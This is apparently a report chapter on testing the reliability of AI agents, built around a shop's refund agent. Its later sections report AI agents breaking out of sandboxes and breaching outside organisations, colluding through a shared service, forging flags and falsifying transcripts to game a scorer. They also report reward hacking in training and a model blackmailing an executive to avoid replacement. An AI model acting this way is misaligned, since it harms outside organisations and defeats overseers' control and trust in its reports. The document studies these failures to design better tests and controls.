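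### What to settle before the first run

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence from the exact configuration in use. The shop should therefore record the versions of the model, prompt, tools, harness and guard, including any monitor's threshold. If any of these changes, the shop should repeat the affected parts of the test.

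The definition of failure has to cover how the agent worked as well as the result. A run is a failure if the agent skips the identity check, even if it happens to refund the right person, while correctly sending an unclear claim to a supervisor counts as a success.

The shop needs two sets of tasks. A random sample of past claims measures how well the agent handles ordinary business. A set of deliberately difficult claims, such as one from a customer who falsely says a supervisor has approved the refund, tests whether the guards work. The shop should report the two results separately, because a combined average would not show how the agent did on either set.

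Someone also has to check the expected results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Agents scored much better on those 26 tasks than on the full set. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the same team's results, reports that agents in GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, could open a file that contained the answers or find copies of them online.

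### Three versions of the same agent

To isolate the guard's effect, the shop should run every task with no guard, with a guard that only blocks, and with a guard that blocks and gives a reason. It should simulate payments so the unguarded agent can do no harm.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) used this design, but its averages don't show how much the results differed between models. With explanations, the guard raised task success by 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and lowered it by 6.5 points for Qwen3.8-27B, so the shop can't assume that another team's average applies to its own model.

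The unguarded runs also show whether the tasks lead the agent to break rules. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested two guards and found no violations with either one, but it also found none without a guard, so the result is no evidence that the guards work.

A guard can raise task success as well as reduce it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which blocking a forbidden action raised task success, because the action would have changed the database in a way the agent couldn't repair.

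A fourth version with a deliberately misleading explanation is also useful. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested guards that predict an action's consequences and send risky actions back for revision. On office tasks, the guards raised the safety score of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. They also lowered task completion for three of the models, by up to 8.4 points, and used 6.3 times as many tokens. Some safety gains remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so those gains can't have come from accurate predictions.

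The shop should report task success, violations, false stops and cost for each version. It can count false stops only if someone has labelled which calls were permitted. In the Jev-Guard experiment, agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with Jev-Guard and 57 with a language-model judge. The individual calls had no labels, so nobody can tell how many of the denials were mistakes.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports both kinds of error.

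| | Violations that got through | Permitted requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate guard, Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Separate guard, GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |

The GPT-6-luna guard did worse on both measures than an agent that simply had the policy in its prompt. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guards, because they judged fixed proposals while the agent could revise its own.

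The customer's time also matters when evaluating a guard. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a guard that mainly blocked tool calls increased the number of messages by 19% to 28% because agents kept retrying, compared with 3% to 13% for a guard that returned instructions for fixing the problem.

### How much one score can vary

An agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so running each task once is not enough to test reliability. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. Each of the 12 combinations attempted the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

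The gap between a combination's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A team that ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could therefore see a 3-point improvement even if the change did nothing.

When the temperature was set to zero, the standard deviation between runs rose in four of the six pairings of model and harness and stayed the same in the other two. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for three of the pairings.

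| Model and harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |

Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-Preview's accuracy by 11 points. It moved the median first difference between two runs from the 5th token to the 56th, but a single early difference could still change the result. In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

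The number of runs needed depends on the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

runs through the whole task set. With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, a 2-point difference takes nine runs and a 1-point difference takes 36. A shop with 100 tasks instead of 500 would have a σ about 2.2 times as large if its tasks vary as much, so it would need about 45 runs to detect a 2-point difference. The total is the same, 4,500 attempts per version.

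These figures come from coding tasks run with models that are no longer the strongest, and neither harness shortened the context during a run. They also cover only repeated runs on fixed tasks, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty.

### Succeeding every time

A customer gets the result of one run, not the average of ten. Pass^k measures an agent's consistency as the probability that it succeeds on the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks. A task with success rate p contributes p^k, so agents with the same 90% average success rate can have very different pass^k scores.

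| | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 70% | 58% |
| Nine tenths always succeed, one tenth always fail | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last agent is the easiest to manage because the shop can identify the claims that always fail and send them to a person. With the first agent, any claim might fail, so the shop can't know in advance which ones to send.

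pass^8 is not the chance that the next eight customers all get the right result. If their claims are a random sample, that chance is 0.9⁸, or 43%, for all three agents. pass^k shows how concentrated the failures are, and a high average is still needed to keep them rare.

To estimate pass^k from m runs of a task with c successes, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

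C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine successes in ten runs, only 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight contain no failure, which gives 20%. Raising 0.9 to the eighth power gives 43%. The group method is correct on average over many tasks, whereas the power method tends to overestimate.

In one study, DeepSWE-Preview in the R2E-Gym harness succeeded in 34.4% of attempts and had a pass^5 (the chance that five attempts at the same task all succeed) of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been about 0.5%, so much of the agent's success came from tasks it could solve nearly every time.

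### How few violations a test can rule out

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a fraction p of runs. The probability that n independent runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean runs, the shop can therefore rule out violation rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Clean runs | Violation rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 3% |
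| 300 | Up to 1% |
| 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Up to 0.1% |

Showing that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. If one run contains a violation, the shop needs about 4,700 in total. The Jev-Guard experiment had no violations in 48 runs, but its 95% interval, calculated with a slightly more cautious formula, extends to 7.41%.

Even one violation in 1,000 conversations may be too many. If the shop's 10,000 daily tool calls come from 500 conversations, that rate would mean one violation every two days.

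The bound assumes that the runs are independent samples of what the agent will meet in use. Running 30 claims 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but only 30 situations. Suppose one kind of claim makes up 2% of the shop's business and always leads to a violation. A random sample of 30 claims has a 55% chance of containing none of these, so all 3,000 runs could be free of violations while the true rate is 2%. With 3,000 different claims, the chance of missing them is practically zero. The shop should therefore use most of its runs on different claims to look for violations, and repeat a smaller set to estimate pass^k.

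The shop can test hard limits differently, by sending forbidden calls directly to the enforcement code, without a model. It should try an unapproved refund of $200.01, a second refund on the same order and a call with a missing record, and the code should deny each one. The 3/n bound is for rules that no code checks exactly, such as the ban on promising what the shop won't do.

Neither pass^k nor the 3/n bound covers situations that the test leaves out. If every test customer writes in English, 3,000 clean runs give no bound for customers who write in Spanish. The same applies to a type of fraud that nobody has tried yet. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

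### Whether more capable models are more reliable

A shop might avoid some of this work by buying a better model. Rabanser and colleagues tested that idea with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 12 measures of reliability, grouped into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it measures |
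|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether success survives failing tools, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

Each model attempted the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 GAIA tasks five times. The researchers also reworded every task five ways and injected tool faults with a probability of 20%. They left safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare disaster.

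They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the same request was worded differently. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, so these are an obvious thing to test for in the refund agent.

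The tracker's scores complicate that conclusion. Across the 15 models, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at about 0.92. The least accurate model (16.7%) has a reliability of 0.69, and the most reliable model (74.6% accurate) has 0.87. But about three quarters of that gap comes from predictability, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that always reports 90% confidence would score 0.83 on predictability if it succeeded 80% of the time and 0.35 if it succeeded 20% of the time, though in both cases its confidence would not help predict which tasks it will fail.

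The measure of outcome consistency gives as much credit for consistent failure as for consistent success. A task with success rate p scores (2p − 1)², so a task that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and so does one that fails 90% of the time. The least accurate model scores 0.80, higher than ten of the others, largely because it fails so regularly. This may help explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A shop should prefer pass^k because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

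Benchmarks that report pass^k show a clearer link between reliability and capability. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), 19 models attempted 467 tasks five times each. The leading models' scores fell by 1.8 to 3.8 points when they had to complete a task all five times, while the score of the small model GPT-5.4-mini fell by 26.3 points. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran business tasks 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average success rate of 32.1% and a pass^20 of 15.5%, while the newer Claude Opus 5 had an average of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%.

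Average success still doesn't predict pass^k well enough to replace measuring it. In the same benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had nearly equal averages, 58.3% and 59.2%, but pass^20 was 46.9% for Astra and 25.4% for Sonnet. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, yet its pass^20 was 17.6%.

The better choice can therefore depend on whether the shop can check several attempts before acting. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of difficult programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so on nine. A programming team with good tests could run Opus 5.5 several times and keep the version that passes. A refund agent pays each refund only once, so Astra would suit it better if the same pattern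 held for the shop's own claims.

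## Failures in deployment and how the rules are revised

An acceptance test covers only the situations that someone thought to include. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems in ways their developers had not planned for. These incidents show which parts of a control loop can fail, but not how often a customer's agent fails, because the companies were training or testing models at the time, often without the safeguards that customers' agents have.

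### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) and had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of success. Between 11 and 13 July, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

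In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to tasks that may be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have not been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to probe their sandboxes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

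METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, the program that marked their work. Within hours the agents found a way to produce a valid flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts as well and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's account better explains why the agents kept going once they could produce the flags. METR based its account on six days of access and about 1,300 long transcripts, which it had to analyse largely with AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

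The agents attacked another company to get around a check of the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never performed that check, so the forged flags would have passed.

The agents also tampered with the record of their actions. METR found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, though the two statements may concern different runs. Because a transcript is only as reliable as the system that executes the tool calls, there is another reason to check refunds against the shop's own records.

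### How a loop strengthens cheating

Training had rewarded similar shortcuts before the July test. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent got into where the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a full reward, which made such behaviour more likely in later attempts.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts when training starts, and that honest attempts pass 30% of the time while cheating attempts pass 90%. If each round scales the use of each method in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of cheating triple every round.

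| Round | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass | Attempts that honestly solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 2.9% | 31.8% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 42.9% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 72.6% | 8.7% |

A team that looked only at the pass rate would think the model was improving. Impossible tasks make this worse because honest attempts never pass, so every rewarded attempt is a cheat. Real training changes a model more gradually, but OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack.

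An agent can drift in the same way without any training if its context includes its past scores. Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one of their examples, an agent that writes social media posts to attract engagement reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. A refund agent that sees customers' ratings could start paying doubtful claims because refunds earn high ratings, which would be a small instance of Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose.

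Cheating seems to be more common when a model can study how its work is scored. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR thought the rate was higher on the second set mainly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though the tasks also differed in other ways. According to a summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. That figure comes from different tasks and models, so it doesn't establish a trend.

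The shop should therefore keep ratings and scores out of the refund agent's context. The shop can judge the agent by something the agent can't influence, such as a supervisor's review of a random sample of claims.

### When a model recognises a test

The ExploitGym agents identified the benchmark they were taking and used its published paper to predict how the scorer worked, which gave them a way to cheat.

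Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. This comparison groups runs by the model's own statements, so the groups may have differed in other ways too.

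An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test could undermine the shop's acceptance test. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 1% of real conversations but in only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the tests. The test would then measure a violation rate of 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%. At that rate, the agent would complete 300 test runs without a violation 43% of the time, although 300 clean runs would normally rule out a rate of 1%. Test claims copied from real conversations are harder to recognise, but the shop should keep measuring violations once the agent is in use.

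### Boundaries that weren't where people thought

Anthropic's incidents involved evaluations it had set up incorrectly. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported the company's 30 July disclosure that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in evaluations going back to April. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

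OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could use a shared internal service that had it. Once the agents gained control of that service, limits on the sandbox couldn't contain them. OpenAI now argues that several independent controls should protect each boundary, because agents may defeat any single one.

The shop can look for such gaps around its refund agent by listing every route to the payment system and sending a forbidden call along each one. It should repeat this whenever someone changes the configuration, since the change may let through calls that were previously blocked.

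### Where the time went

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Another agency's website had already refused it data. The agent copied internal files and non-public aggregate statistics, but the government believes it did not reach any personal data, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

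Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Their dates show three separate delays.

| Period | Days | State of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI hadn't recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The agency had the warning, but the prime minister's office didn't |

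OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. It then emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff checked that inbox once a day. Even instant detection would have removed only 54 of the 92 days, so a faster monitor would not have been enough.

In the Hugging Face case, alarms came before the attack, but the responses were too weak. On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages. The staff on duty advised that the run could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. On 20 July, 23 days after the first of these alarms,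 OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack.

### Ashby's homeostat

The repair of 5 and 6 July closed particular routes, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still ran on a model that training had rewarded for probing. Sometimes the controller itself has to change, and Ashby built a machine that made such changes automatically.

Ashby completed the homeostat in 1948 and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four connected units, each with a magnetic needle that moved in response to currents from all four. A disturbed needle returned to the middle if the settings were suitable; otherwise, the needles swung further away. When a needle passed a set limit, a switch changed how the unit responded by moving to another of its 25 positions, which held randomly chosen settings. The switch kept moving until it reached a setting that held the needle within its limits.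 Ashby called this ability to find a stable arrangement ultrastability.

The numerical loop from the first section works in the same way if a slower loop can change k, the strength of the correction. At k = 2.5, the output swung more widely with each step and reached −0.125 at step 3. Suppose the slower loop resets k whenever the output leaves the range from 0 to 20. If it sets k to 0.5, the next outputs are about 4.9, 7.5 and 8.7, and the loop settles at 10.

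The slower loop, which revises the rules, has to wait long enough to see whether a new setting works. It also needs its own reliable sensor. Customer complaints can be a poor one, because if the shop revises its rules to reduce them, it may end up with an agent that pays everyone.

Trying random settings would be too risky with real payments, and it can be very slow. Ashby recognised that such a search becomes practical when a system can keep the parts that already work. Suppose ten settings each have four possible values, only one of which is right. Guessing all ten together takes about a million attempts on average, but testing each setting separately and keeping the right values takes about 40. This is a good reason to change one rule at a time and rerun old cases after each change.

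### Revising one rule

If the shop has logged every run's steps, versions and check results, it can work out after a failure which part of the loop to change.

| What failed | Evidence in the log | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The agent's score rose while claims went wrong | The measure of success |
| Sensor | The check ran but found nothing wrong | What the check can observe |
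| Boundary | The action never went through the check | The routes around the check |
| Response | An alarm came, but the agent carried on | Who has to stop the agent, and how soon |

Suppose the refund agent can also issue store credit. In one month, the log shows 12 cases where the code blocked a second full refund on an order and the agent then issued the same amount as credit. This is a boundary failure, because the once-per-order check covers only refunds. Adding a sentence to the prompt might make these cases rarer, but a check on the credit tool can prevent them.

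The shop first tries a rule that allows only one payment of any kind per order. It tests the rule by rerunning the 12 failures and 500 legitimate credits from the past. The rule blocks all 12 failures, but it also blocks 15 of the legitimate credits, or 3%, which is above the shop's 1% limit for false stops. Most of the 15 were small credits for late delivery on orders where the customer had already received a refund for one item.

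A better rule caps the total refunds and credits on an order at what the customer paid. It also blocks all 12 failures, but only two of the 500 legitimate credits, or 0.4%. With a sample that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, so the shop has to keep counting false stops after it introduces the rule.

If the shop had edited the prompt and lowered a monitor's threshold on the same day, it couldn't have told which change caused a new false stop. In an emergency, it should stop the agent first and look for the right rule afterwards. The shop then keeps the 12 cases as permanent tests and adds variations that use other tools and wording. Without the variations, it will know only that it has closed the old route, as OpenAI had done by 7 July.

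### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI made many changes at once, which is reasonable after a break-in but makes it hard to tell which helped. One reverses the judgement staff made on 27 June. Monitors now examine models' reasoning and actions in frontier training and evaluation, and OpenAI aims to notify staff of anything concerning within 30 minutes. OpenAI expects the people alerted to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false.

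OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI expanded it after studying the incident. The result also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have given the same warning.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also gave models the harness and instructions that customers' agents use. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. But tests of a model's full abilities deliberately leave out such safeguards, so those tests still depend on the boundary.

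The boundary failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second pause in three months. Training resumed on 1 October under a stricter rule. Frontier models now train on stored copies of web pages and have no live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

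During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This is better evidence than replaying the July incident, because the agents could look for new routes. They found software flaws and configuration errors that let them leave sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI fixed these faults. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it reported finding no way to reach the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or that the monitors would detect.

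On 22 October, the outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

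None of this shows whether OpenAI has removed the cause in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should ask whether a developer's planned countermeasures address the root causes, but METR's own August investigation didn't cover them. OpenAI plans to use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and to intervene when misbehaviour during training passes set thresholds. It could test these changes by measuring out-of-bounds probing in a new training run with the same method it used for the old one.

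Reporting was faster in at least one case. Infobae reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that live monitoring had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another unauthorised access within 48 hours.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company also searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and told the same committee that it had found no similar cases on Australian sites. The search could reveal past failures but doesn't test whether the revised environments would prevent new ones.

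Governments can revise the rules too, though more slowly. On 10 November, Australia's prime minister accepted all the recommendations of a review prompted by the Medicare breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports him saying that they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review only asks officials to consider such a duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. In October, both companies told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, and acknowledged that they could still choose whether to notify anyone.
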